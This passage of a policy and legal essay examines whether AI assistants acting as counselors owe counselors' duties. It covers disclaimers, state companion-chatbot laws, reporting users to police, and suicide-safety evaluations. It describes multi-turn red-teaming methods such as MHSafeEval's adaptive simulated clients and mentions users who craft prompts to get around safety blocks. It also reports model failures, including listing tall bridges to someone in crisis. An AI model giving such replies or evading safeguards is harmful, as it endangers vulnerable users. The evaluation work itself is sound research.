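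A court could decide the question either way, and the second sign would probably matter most. American courts often enforce releases that people sign for gyms and ski slopes, because these activities are optional. A provider would compare itself to a gym. That comparison is fair for most of what its assistant does, but becomes harder to defend as the assistant does more of a counselor's work. The test therefore leans toward the functional-role standard, because it considers how the public uses a service as well as how the contract describes it.

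Two of the hospital's other arguments would be familiar to AI companies. The hospital claimed that it should at least be able to refuse liability to charity patients. Tobriner saw no difference between paying and nonpaying patients, so Ruth's use of a free account would probably do little to protect a provider. The hospital also argued that research medicine has no settled standards yet. Tobriner replied that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would itself reflect the experimental nature of the treatment. On his reasoning, a company could ask for a standard of care that takes account of how new its technology is, but it could not ask to be exempt from one altogether.

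A waiver also binds only the people who agree to it. Ruth's husband has never opened an account, so if Ruth hurt him, her acceptance of the terms could not waive his claim.

### New York's attempt to rule disclaimers out

A legislature can also decide in advance that a notice will not protect a company. A New York bill would do this. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263* (2025) and the amended version from May 2026, *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025), show how much the effect of such a clause depends on the duty it is attached to.

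| | Original bill | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| What an operator may not let a chatbot do | Give any substantive response, information or advice that would be unlawful from an unlicensed person | Impersonate a licensed practitioner, real or fictitious, in a way that would be unlawful for a person |
| Who can enforce it | People who suffered damage, by suing | The attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day |
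| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Required, but the operator cannot escape liability "merely" by giving it | Required, but the operator cannot escape liability by giving it |
| Exception | None | The user deliberately got around the terms of service or the safeguards |

The original bill followed the functional-role standard, because its coverage depended on the advice given. The amended bill follows the claimed-role standard, as business groups had asked. The Business Council, a New York lobby group, argued in its April memo *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) that the bill should cover only systems that claim or imply they hold a license. It also objected that the disclaimer clause would impose strict liability on companies that honestly told users they were talking to an AI. The sponsors narrowed the bill to impersonation but kept the clause, and even dropped the word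 "merely" from it.

The council's objection had some force against the original version of the bill, under which a company that was honest with its users could still have been liable for the advice. It has little force against the amended version, because a banner identifying a chatbot as software does not make the company honest if the chatbot poses as a psychologist. The bill also covers impersonation of an "actual or fictitious practitioner", which includes an invented psychiatrist and so addresses much of Character Technologies' argument. The novelist should still be safe, because the bill applies only to impersonation that would be unlawful for a person.

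The amended bill would do almost nothing for Ruth. Her assistant has not claimed a license, she could not sue under the bill, and the bill's disclaimer clause applies only to liability "under this section". If she brought an ordinary negligence claim in New York, the provider could use its notices as it can now.

The bill is not law. LegiScan's legislative history, *NY S07263* (2025), shows that the Senate sent the amended version to its Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, and lists no vote on passage. On June 1, the Assembly's version had reached the stage before a final vote. If neither chamber acts by the end of the year, when the two-year session ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

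### How often models still give disclaimers

These legal arguments all assume that the user received a notice. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, tested how often the models provide one. They wrote 19 short cases, most of them about a mental health condition such as depression or panic disorder, and worded each in three ways, as a clinician, a relative and the person affected might. They asked 41 models for recommendations, collected 35,055 replies, and had one of those models, GPT-5.6 Luna, classify every reply.

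Only 11% of the replies included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, not a doctor, or not qualified to give medical advice. The rate was 14% for patients and relatives and 6% for clinicians. Twenty-one of the models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their replies, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. There was no clear pattern by company or model generation, so the results don't show that disclaimers are disappearing.

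Advice to see a professional was far more common, appearing in 85% of all replies and 95% of those to patients and relatives. These figures may be somewhat high, because in a sample that people also checked, the classifying model found such advice in 85% of replies and the human coders found it in 74%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a professional in practically every reply to a patient or relative and almost never included a disclaimer. For the user, a referral is better than a bare disclaimer, which mainly protects the company. A referral gives Ruth something to do, and it is most of what Justice Kaufman would have asked of the pastors in *Nally*.

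However, the test provides little evidence about Ruth's fortieth night. Flathers and colleagues sent single messages that described symptoms and asked for treatment, so a referral was an obvious reply. Ruth asks for company and for help with what to tell her husband. The researchers also accessed the models through developer interfaces, without a company's own instructions, so they did not capture any notice that an app displays around the chat.

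### Do users notice, believe or act on them?

Direct evidence is limited. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a paper by a high school student, reports an experiment in which 52 people each rated about ten short paragraphs of general advice on finance, medicine or AI. The paragraphs had either no disclaimer or one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. Average trust in the paragraphs was high, at 3.94 out of 5.

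People in the study who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the version rated most influential. They can't have been influenced by a sentence that wasn't there, so the question was evidently a bad measure. The sample was also small and unusually well educated, and nobody in it was in distress or had to act on the advice. The experiment therefore can't show that disclaimers fail. In written comments, however, some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one had more confidence in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limits. If that reaction is common, a disclaimer meant to discourage people from relying on an AI could lead them to rely on it more.

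*Speaking to No One* (Brosnahan and Lipińska, April 2026) goes further. It argues that people learn to discount disclaimers because a fluent and sympathetic conversation follows each one, so the notice becomes "a ritualised preface". The paper is a philosophical argument about why some users develop delusions about chatbots, and it presents no new data. It also deals mainly with statements that a system is not conscious, rather than statements that it is not a therapist.

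Brosnahan and Lipińska's explanation is still plausible for Ruth. They describe a user who tells a chatbot that it understands her better than anyone. The chatbot replies, in the same warm tone as before, that it doesn't understand things as people do, and she concludes that it isn't allowed to admit the truth. The warm tone continues the relationship that the words deny, and a lonely person may give more weight to the tone. An assistant that tells Ruth it is no counselor, and then asks how long she has felt this way, puts her in much the same position. Brosnahan and Lipińska infer that a system has to be honest in how it behaves, and suggest interruptions or limits on continuity, which companies have little commercial reason to adopt.

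### Can a reminder do harm?

Brosnahan and Lipińska also think that correction can make things worse. In their view, a clinician who treats a patient's attachment to a chatbot as a simple mistake threatens something that gives the patient's life meaning and offers nothing to replace it, so the patient holds on more tightly. They recommend gradually drawing the patient back into contact with other people.

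An argument about clinicians can't settle whether an automatic reminder has the same effect; that would take experiments. But Ruth's case illustrates the risk. Suppose she writes at eleven at night that she sees no point in going on, and the assistant answers that it is only a program and cannot help with this. The reply is accurate, and it might protect the provider against a claim that it posed as a counselor. But Ruth has told nobody else, and she now learns that she hasn't really told anyone. If the assistant instead stayed in the conversation, made clear what it could not do, and helped her work out whom to call that night, she would learn the same limits and also have someone to turn to.

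## What would the duties require an assistant and its provider to do?

An assistant could carry out a good part of a counselor's duties by what it says. It could ask about suicide and bring the subject up again the next night, explain its limits, and suggest better help. The provider would have to carry out other duties, such as finding out what the assistant does badly, controlling who reads the conversations, and paying people to step in when talking to the assistant is not enough. Some duties would not transfer because they depend on a license or on being in the same room as the client.

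Suppose that on the sixty-first night Ruth writes that her husband has moved out and that she doesn't see the point of going on. How well the assistant can respond depends partly on what it did in the weeks before.

### Before the crisis

Counselors work within the limits of their competence and consult a supervisor when a case goes beyond them. An assistant can do something similar by declining questions it should not answer. If Ruth asked whether to stop taking an antidepressant, it could refer her to whoever prescribed it. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) mentions a chatbot user who stopped her medication after hearing that she "wasn't actually schizophrenic".

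But a model can't reliably assess its own limits, so the provider has to find them by testing. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, concluded from its tests of Claude that a general assistant can't reliably balance the roles of informing, listening and referring. It advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support. A human counselor with the same weakness could turn away unsuitable clients or train under supervision, but an assistant talks with whoever opens the app and has no supervisor to consult during a conversation.

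Therapists also begin by agreeing with the client on what the therapy is and is not, a practice called role induction. As Pendse and colleagues describe it, the therapist explains what support they offer and why it might help, how the relationship differs from a friendship or a romance, and when they would have to break confidentiality. They discuss confidentiality before the client discloses anything sensitive. They also explain their method and what the client can do if it isn't helping.

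Ruth never had this conversation, because she came for help with a budget. Starting with another task seems to be common. In one interview study that Pendse and colleagues cite, none of the participants had started using chatbots for mental health support, and several had started with programming. By the time such users mention their feelings, the chatbot has given them weeks of competent answers about other things, and they may trust it just as much about their marriages. Acute distress can also make people quicker to accept new information as fact and act on it.

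An assistant could still do role induction late. Pendse and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should notice when a conversation turns to mental health, explain what it can and cannot do, and ask what kind of support the person wants. It would then save the answer in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Ruth's third or fourth evening, the assistant could offer to help her think through her marriage, tell her that it cannot diagnose her or call anyone for her, and warn her that it will ask directly about suicide if she sounds in danger. She would then know what to expect, which she would not learn from a disclaimer about what the assistant is not. This matters because users in the studies that Pendse and colleagues review felt shocked and rejected when a safety mechanism suddenly closed a topic, and some worked out prompts to get around it.

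The provider has to make sure the explanation is true, since the model has no information about who reads flagged conversations unless the company supplies it. Informed consent would transfer only in part. A counselor can see whether a client has understood, but a click from someone in despair is weak evidence of understanding, so the assistant would have to return to the subject when the person is feeling better. No trial has yet shown that role induction by a chatbot helps anyone. Pendse and colleagues offer a design but concede that extra steps could drive away people who chose a chatbot because it was easy.

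Confidentiality depends mostly on the provider, which alone can decide how long to keep the conversations, which employees may open them and whether to train new models on them. The assistant can avoid bringing up Ruth's despair when she returns to her budget, since someone may be looking over her shoulder, and it can answer truthfully when she asks who might read what she writes. The therapist characters that the Consumer Federation of America tested promised secrecy, but the assistant must not, because it cannot keep that promise.

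### The sixty-first night

Counselors assess the risk of suicide by asking about it. Research reviews have found no evidence that asking causes suicidal thoughts. Many clinics use the Columbia scale, a short list of questions that begins with whether the person has wished to be dead and then covers thoughts of suicide, a method, an intention to act and a plan.

The assistant should therefore ask Ruth, in plain words, whether she is thinking about killing herself. Suppose she says she thinks about it most nights and has thought about how, but doesn't mean to do anything tonight. The assistant would ask whether she has tried to kill herself before, what has stopped her so far, and whether the thing she thought of using is in the house. If it is, the assistant would suggest putting it out of reach or giving it to someone until she feels safer.

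A counselor would also watch her face, hear how long she took to answer, and perhaps have her doctor's notes. The assistant has only what she types. Even clinicians with all of this information predict suicide poorly, so the assistant should use her answers to decide what to do next rather than to predict whether she will die by suicide. The provider should make sure the assistant asks about suicide, even late in a long conversation, and run a separate detector in case it doesn't.

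Ruth then writes that the assistant is the only one who understands her. An assistant can come closest to a counselor's boundaries by staying warm without claiming to love or need her, and without encouraging her to rely on it alone. It could tell her it is glad she wrote, and ask who else she would want to tell about tonight. OpenAI has set a similar goal for its models, which should "support and respect users' real-world relationships". The provider controls product features that can work against this goal, such as a flattering tone or notifications that prompt Ruth to return.

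One of a counselor's boundaries, being unavailable between sessions, does not transfer to an assistant that answers at any hour. The gap between weekly sessions gives clients a reason to try things for themselves and talk to other people. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. That is a reasonable substitute on most nights, but on this one it could be the worst message Ruth receives.

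She next needs a referral. The assistant should give her the number of the 988 crisis line and explain that she can call or text it now. It should also suggest a less urgent step for the morning, such as an appointment with her doctor. If she refuses, a counselor would have to end the relationship, but the assistant should continue it and ask what puts her off. If she can't face explaining everything again, it can write a short summary for her to read aloud. The provider has to keep crisis line numbers correct for every country. It could also build a button that connects her to a crisis counselor and, with her permission, passes the summary on.

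Ruth doesn't want to call a stranger, but she agrees to tell her sister. The assistant helps her write a two-sentence message saying she has been thinking about suicide and would like company. She sends it, her sister phones, and the assistant suggests that she stop typing and take the call. Ruth carries out this handover to human help herself. If she had written that she was about to act and then gone silent, the assistant could have done no more than tell her to call 911, because only the provider could have contacted anyone for her.

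A counselor would continue Ruth's care by scheduling another appointment, and would probably phone if she missed it. An assistant that remembers their conversation can open the next one, the following evening, by asking how the night went and whether her sister came. But it usually has to wait until she writes. The provider would have to decide deliberately to have it check on users who go quiet, and many users would find that intrusive. The provider also has to avoid abandoning her by accident, for instance by retiring the model without notice or suspending her account for talking about suicide.

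### What two states already require

The law requires very little of what happened that evening. California and New York both regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user, but their laws focus mainly on providing a crisis number.

Ruth's assistant is probably a companion chatbot under California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), although its provider never marketed it as one. The law covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by keeping up a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but a general-purpose assistant has other uses too. The law firm Bass Berry warns that the law may affect chatbots not designed purely for social interaction.

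New York's law covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship, and took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Its exemption is wider than California's. The law leaves out systems used "primarily" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, according to a summary by EACCNY, a business chamber. A provider could argue that its assistant is exempt by citing surveys such as Pew's, in which far more chatbot users had searched for information than had sought emotional support. Ruth's protection under these laws in New York may therefore depend on the word "primarily".

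| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Must prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services | Must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer users to crisis services |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, always, with a reminder every three hours | For all users, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours |
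| Publication | Protocol on the company's website; yearly reports to the state from July 2027 | None listed |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Attorney general only, up to $15,000 a day |

The New York duties come from the State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) and the enacted text of Senate Bill S3008C. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* gives the penalty and confirms that users cannot sue.

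On the sixty-first night, both laws would apply only if Ruth had expressed suicidal thoughts. "I don't see the point of going on" may not be enough, and according to legal commentary on Mondaq, New York's law does not define what counts as an expression of self-harm. A counselor would settle the doubt by asking her. Neither law requires the assistant to ask, to help her write to her sister, or to bring the subject up again the next evening. A provider could show her a banner with a phone number, let the assistant continue the breathing exercises, and have a good argument that it had complied.

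California's law might even discourage the question. From July 2027, companies must report each year on their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Taken literally, that covers the whole conversation with Ruth. A more sensible reading covers only replies that encourage suicide or give instructions for it, but a cautious company might prefer to show the banner and say as little as possible. The same section requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and the legal newspaper Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on what those are. The best-tested way to measure it in an individual is to ask the person questions.

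The companies must also report how many crisis referrals they issued, which measures how often a banner appeared but not whether anyone called. Still, the California law would help Ruth's lawyers in two ways. She could sue under it herself, and its duties add to those in other laws, so a company that complied could still face a negligence claim.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, comes closer to a counselor's duties than either statute, though it is not law. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026), the company reorganized the document around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, respect human agency, and act with care. Care includes attending to people's circumstances and "following relevant social and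 professional norms", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new part on context covers how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants.

In Ruth's case, these two ideas would require much of what the functional-role standard requires. The model should take account of sixty nights of history, and it should follow a counselor's professional norms if those are the relevant ones. But the two ideas leave open which norms are relevant, and the two standards differ on that question. OpenAI could say that the norms relevant to a general-purpose assistant are those of a helpful, well-informed stranger.

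Respect for human agency could also conflict with care if Ruth refused to contact anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. According to the passage, the model should instead raise considerations and help the user reflect. Counselors also respect a client's choices, except when the client's life is in immediate danger. A suicidal woman who declines help is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with such cases.

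The companies' crisis policies are more concrete. When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT gives the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, and a directory of helplines elsewhere. Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model, to scan Claude.ai conversations for signs of suicidal thinking. When the classifier finds them, the user sees a banner with helplines from ThroughLine, a company that specializes in crisis support. The banner also appears for fiction about suicide and for people asking how to help someone else, so the novelist with the despairing widower would see it too. Users may also get a digital safety plan, which Anthropic describes as a short personal plan for when suicidal thoughts come up.

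OpenAI has gone further toward a handover with *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, which lets an adult name one person for the company to alert. If automated systems detect a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then read the conversation. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way, with no transcript. This meets several of a counselor's duties, because the user chooses the contact in advance, hears about the alert before it goes out, and keeps the details private. OpenAI stresses that the feature is not an emergency service. It could have helped Ruth on the sixty-first night only if she had already named a contact and that person had accepted the invitation.

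OpenAI treats danger to other people differently from self-harm. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), it says that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". For a user at risk of self-harm, the policy mentions crisis resources and, for teenagers with linked accounts, alerts to parents. Under this policy, Ruth's despair would therefore probably not lead OpenAI to notify the police, but her threat to kill her husband could.

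Anthropic has reported users too. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two such reports in six weeks and criticized the company for publishing no threshold for either. A counselor could not withhold that threshold, because role induction includes explaining in advance when they would break a confidence. A company that does not publish its threshold cannot give users the same explanation.

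The father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide in Florida in October 2025, alleges in a lawsuit against Google that the company flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it, according to Lior, in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* The number is hard to interpret without knowing what triggered the flags. But if they concerned suicide, Google's alleged inaction would be like that of a counselor who noted a client's danger 38 times without changing the treatment, which would be hard to defend.

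### How many alarms would be false?

A company should not automate reports to the police, the most drastic kind of escalation, because even an accurate detector could flag mostly harmless conversations. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000,000 conversations contain a real threat to someone, and that a detector catches 90% of the real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. It will find 9 of the 10 threats, but it will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless conversations. Fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct, because harmless conversations far outnumber threats.

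Now suppose people review every flag. They recognize 90% of the real threats they see and wrongly pass on 2% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Real threats | Harmless conversations | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Reported after human review | about 8 | about 20 | 29% |

Review would lead to far fewer mistaken reports, but it would also miss one more threat. Most of the remaining reports would still concern harmless people. Employees would also have read the private conversations of about 1,000 users who had threatened nobody. At ten minutes each, that would take roughly 170 hours for every million conversations.

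The results depend heavily on how strict the reviewers are. In February 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had made its reporting criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to make a report. A looser rule should catch more real threats, but if it led reviewers to report 5% of false alarms instead of 2%, the number of harmless people reported per million conversations would rise from 20 to about 50. Adding reviewers would not necessarily help. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), about a dozen OpenAI employees looked at the Tumbler Ridge shooter's posts before the company decided not to make a report.

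These rates are an illustration, and OpenAI's actual numbers must be very different. If each of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users had one conversation a week, the rates in the table would produce about 25,000 police reports a week. OpenAI says it made just over 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Real threats may be much rarer than 10 in a million, or OpenAI may report only the most extreme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company did not break the figure down, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, adds that it gave no baseline for comparison. The most useful missing number is how many of those reports involved real threats. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which could include that number.

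Flags for suicide risk would be correct much more often, because the risk is more common. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users comes to 1,500 in a million. A detector with the same error rates would find 1,350 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 other people, so more than half of its flags would be correct. A mistake also does less harm if the only result is a helpline number on the screen. It therefore makes sense to show a crisis banner automatically, but to require a person's judgment before telling anyone outside the conversation.

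False alarms, and the mistaken reviews that follow, would most often affect people who use the assistant as a counselor. Someone who asks for recipes will almost never trigger a detector for violence, but a woman who writes every night about a husband she is furious with might do so fairly often. At the average false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Ruth would have about a 6% chance of at least one false flag in sixty nights. If the rate for conversations like hers were 2%, the chance would be about 70%. Both figures assume that the nights are independent, which is not quite true.

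### What a report can cost

Reporting a user's threats to law enforcement can also work. In March 2026, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida began confiding in ChatGPT about a breakup, and soon threatened to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations, reviewers read them, and the company told the FBI. According to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a *USA Today* report, local officers checked on the woman and found she had saved many threatening messages from him. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges in August and received eight years of probation.

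This case shows why a threat sometimes first appears in a counseling conversation. The victim also had evidence of her own, which most flagged cases will lack. The officers received only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. That was enough here, but in a less clear case the replies would matter, because a sentence that looks like a plan can be an answer to the assistant's question about the worst thing the person had imagined.

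Ruth has less legal protection for what she says than a therapy patient does. A therapist has a duty of confidentiality, and the patient also has a privilege, a right to keep what was said in therapy out of court. In 1996, the U.S. Supreme Court recognized this privilege in federal courts for confidential talks with licensed psychotherapists, and the states have their own versions. The privilege generally depends on the professional's license, so it does not cover an assistant, even one that acts as a counselor. If Ruth's marriage ended in a custody dispute, her husband's lawyer could ask for sixty nights of her conversations. If she had said the same things to a therapist, she could usually have claimed the privilege and objected.

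A provider can't create a legal privilege by promising one in its terms. It can reduce the risk of disclosure by keeping less data and letting users delete conversations permanently. But the assistant needs some history to notice that Ruth is getting worse, and her family would need the transcript to prove that the provider had treated her carelessly. A legislature could grant a privilege, with an exception for serious threats like the one therapists have. Without one, an assistant that was honest in its role induction would have to tell Ruth that a court might order the company to hand over what she writes.

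Police visits can themselves cause harm. American police officers have killed people during welfare checks, including people whose worried relatives had called. An officer who hears that an AI company has reported a threat of murder will arrive expecting violence. In the example above, about 20 of every 28 such visits would be to someone harmless. A visit could also end in involuntary hospitalization, which Pendse and colleagues say patients often experience without understanding why. And an angry spouse with access to Ruth's phone could type a threat into her account, leading the provider to report her to the police.

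Fear of all this could make the detector less useful. Pendse and colleagues cite studies in which people disguised parts of their experience when they wrote to chatbots because they worried about privacy. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Florida case, also raises the concern that users will censor themselves. Suppose that half of the ten people with real intentions learned to keep quiet. The detector would then find only four or five of the ten, but it would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. Nobody has measured how large this effect is for AI assistants, and people who stop writing are hard to count.

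Consent given in advance would remove part of the difficulty for users who are a danger only to themselves. Some people with recurring mental health crises write an advance directive, a record of how they want to be treated when they are unwell. Pendse and colleagues propose an optional version for chatbots, where users describe what a crisis looks like for them and what tends to help. Ruth could have named her sister and asked that nobody send the police unless her life was in immediate danger. OpenAI's trusted contact is a narrow form of this. But someone who has told nobody about her despair is unlikely to go into the settings and nominate a person to hear about it. The assistant would have had to suggest it to Ruth during the first week, when she was still writing mostly about her marriage.

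## How can anyone check that the duties are met?

Most published tests of how chatbots respond to a person in crisis cover a single conversation, and many cover a single message. Ruth's assistant could pass all of them and still fail her, because a counselor's duties depend on what the client has revealed over weeks. A regulator, a judge, Ruth's sister or anyone else needs to know what a test measures before relying on its score.

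### Why single replies mislead

Adam Raine's parents base part of their case on two test scores. According to Raine and Raine, the GPT-5 system card (a safety report published with a model) suggests that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o, the model their son used, on one harmful question at a time. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions. In multi-turn tests, which cover a whole conversation, it scored 73.5%. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones.

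Length may not explain the whole gap. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company builds its harder tests around cases its models were handling badly, so a lower score can also reflect harder cases. But newer models show a similar gap.

In September 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Fable 5.1 on conversations about suicide and self-harm. For the multi-turn test, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model writes that user's messages. A conversation counts as a success only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

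| Model | Single message, no system prompt | Whole conversation, no system prompt | Whole conversation, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (±14) | 100% |

The last two columns differ because Anthropic gives the model standing instructions in its own app. A company that builds a counseling service on the model has to write its own instructions. A court should therefore ask for scores from the product Ruth used, not from the model alone.

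The margins of error are also wide. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, a result of 60% ± 14 implies a sample of about 50 conversations, so the two-point difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 isn't meaningful. Scores from different dates can't be safely compared either, because Anthropic routinely revises its tests. It had earlier reported 86% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the lower scores in 2026 don't show that its models got worse.

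The reviewers' comments are more useful than the percentages. The reviewers found Fable 5.1 more likely than the previous version to ask users directly about suicidal thoughts, which Ruth's assistant failed to do in the kind transcript. But they also found that it sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help, which would undermine a counselor's own referral.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports the share of individual replies that comply with its policies. The replies come from tests with simulated users who adapt to what the model says, a method OpenAI introduced before it released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. On self-harm, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 96.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that replaced it in August, scored 90.1%.

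A score of 90.1% per reply may not be much better than Anthropic's 60% per conversation. If each reply had an independent 90.1% chance of complying, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 12% chance of containing no violation. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share of conversations without one should be higher, but nobody can calculate it from the published figure.

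OpenAI acknowledged that the drop on self-harm was statistically significant. It also said that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and that it would investigate the difference. Both findings could be right, because the simulated users are adversarial and most real users are not.

A company can also release a model before there is a test that would reveal its failures. In October 2025, OpenAI ran a new mental health test on the version of GPT-5 it had released that August, which scored 27.3%. An updated version scored 92.6%. Later models do not always keep such gains. On the mental health test in a subsequent OpenAI system card, the updated version scored 94.4% and the newer GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3%.

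### MHSafeEval and the counselor's part in the harm

A percentage does not show what kind of failure occurred. Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, sort failures by the part an AI counselor plays in them. They ask whether the AI or the user started the harmful course of the conversation, and whether the AI contributed to it directly or indirectly. The answers give four roles, which Ruth's assistant might play as follows:

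- Perpetrator. Unprompted, it tells her that she ruined her marriage.
- Instigator. It suggests that her friends must be tired of hearing about her husband, and she stops calling them.
- Facilitator. She wants to cut off her sister, and it writes the message.
- Enabler. She writes that nobody would miss her, and it repeats the thought back sympathetically without questioning it.

Lee and colleagues combine these roles with seven kinds of harm: toxic language, false statements, gaslighting (making clients doubt their own experience), encouraging dependency, blaming, treating normal feelings as illness, and dismissing a client's concerns. For each of the 28 combinations, a language model plays a client with one of 58 psychological profiles and talks to the AI counselor for up to ten turns. The same model then grades the conversation's severity from 1 to 5. If the grade is 1, the model changes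 the client's approach, for example by bringing up past failures, and tries again up to five times. The system saves the worst conversation for each combination, which keeps it searching for unusual failures instead of repeating the easy ones.

The researchers tested eight models and counted a grade of 2 or more as a clinically significant failure. With repeated tries, they produced such a failure in 91.4% (MiniMax M2.5) to 99.7% (Gemma 4) of attempts. Without repeated tries, the rates ranged from 52.9% to 87.3%. When they removed the multi-turn conversations, their success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 98% to 16%. Refusing didn't protect a model much, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had a refusal rate of 86% but still failed 97% of the time.

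These results show that a determined search can nearly always find a failure, not that nine in ten counseling conversations go wrong. If a model had a one-in-three chance of failing each independent try, it would fail at least once in six tries 91% of the time.

The threshold is also low. In one conversation graded 2, a client says that coworkers are deliberately leaving them out of meetings. The counselor calls exclusion painful and gently asks whether there might be other explanations. The test classes this as gaslighting, but cognitive therapists routinely ask such questions. The conversation belongs to one of the three combinations on which human annotators agreed least, all in the enabler role. The automated grades for these combinations are also doubtful, especially since GPT-4o mini, a small model, played the client, revised the approach and did the grading. Lee and colleagues left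 out the largest models because testing them would have cost too much.

The main gap in MHSafeEval as a test of a counselor's duties is that its list of harms leaves out failing to ask about suicide and failing to refer someone. An assistant could therefore get a perfect score without ever mentioning a doctor. The test could catch the transcript in which the assistant agrees that Ruth's family would be better off without her, and it might flag the transcript in which the assistant is kind for encouraging dependency.

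### Who wrote the cases, and who graded them

The best-known tests of 2025 were smaller and relied more on people. One, a Stanford-led study described in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), examined whether language models could replace therapists. In it, GPT-4o listed tall bridges for someone who had just lost a job. Researchers at RAND put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each and compared the answers with clinicians' ratings of how risky each question was. The chatbots were careful with the most dangerous questions and inconsistent with those of intermediate risk. At Brown University, psychologists reviewed conversations with models that researchers had told to act as therapists, and the team identified 15 kinds of ethical risk.

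Since then, researchers have used simulated users to test far more conversations, and automated graders have taken over most of the marking. Whether those graders can be trusted depends on how closely they match clinicians. Spring Health, a mental health company, measured this for VERA-MH, its open test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Clinicians and a language model used the same guide to rate simulated conversations with general-purpose chatbots, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and directed the person to human help. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the grader's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. On these fairly concrete questions, the grader was about as reliable as another clinician. Unlike MHSafeEval, VERA-MH also covers the duties to assess risk and refer people.

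Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a much larger test in August 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models released since May 2024, and scored the models on 14 behaviors. To make the simulated users realistic, it used information from the companies about how people write to chatbots. According to Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI safety gaps*, the companies scanned a week of chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, not the conversations themselves.

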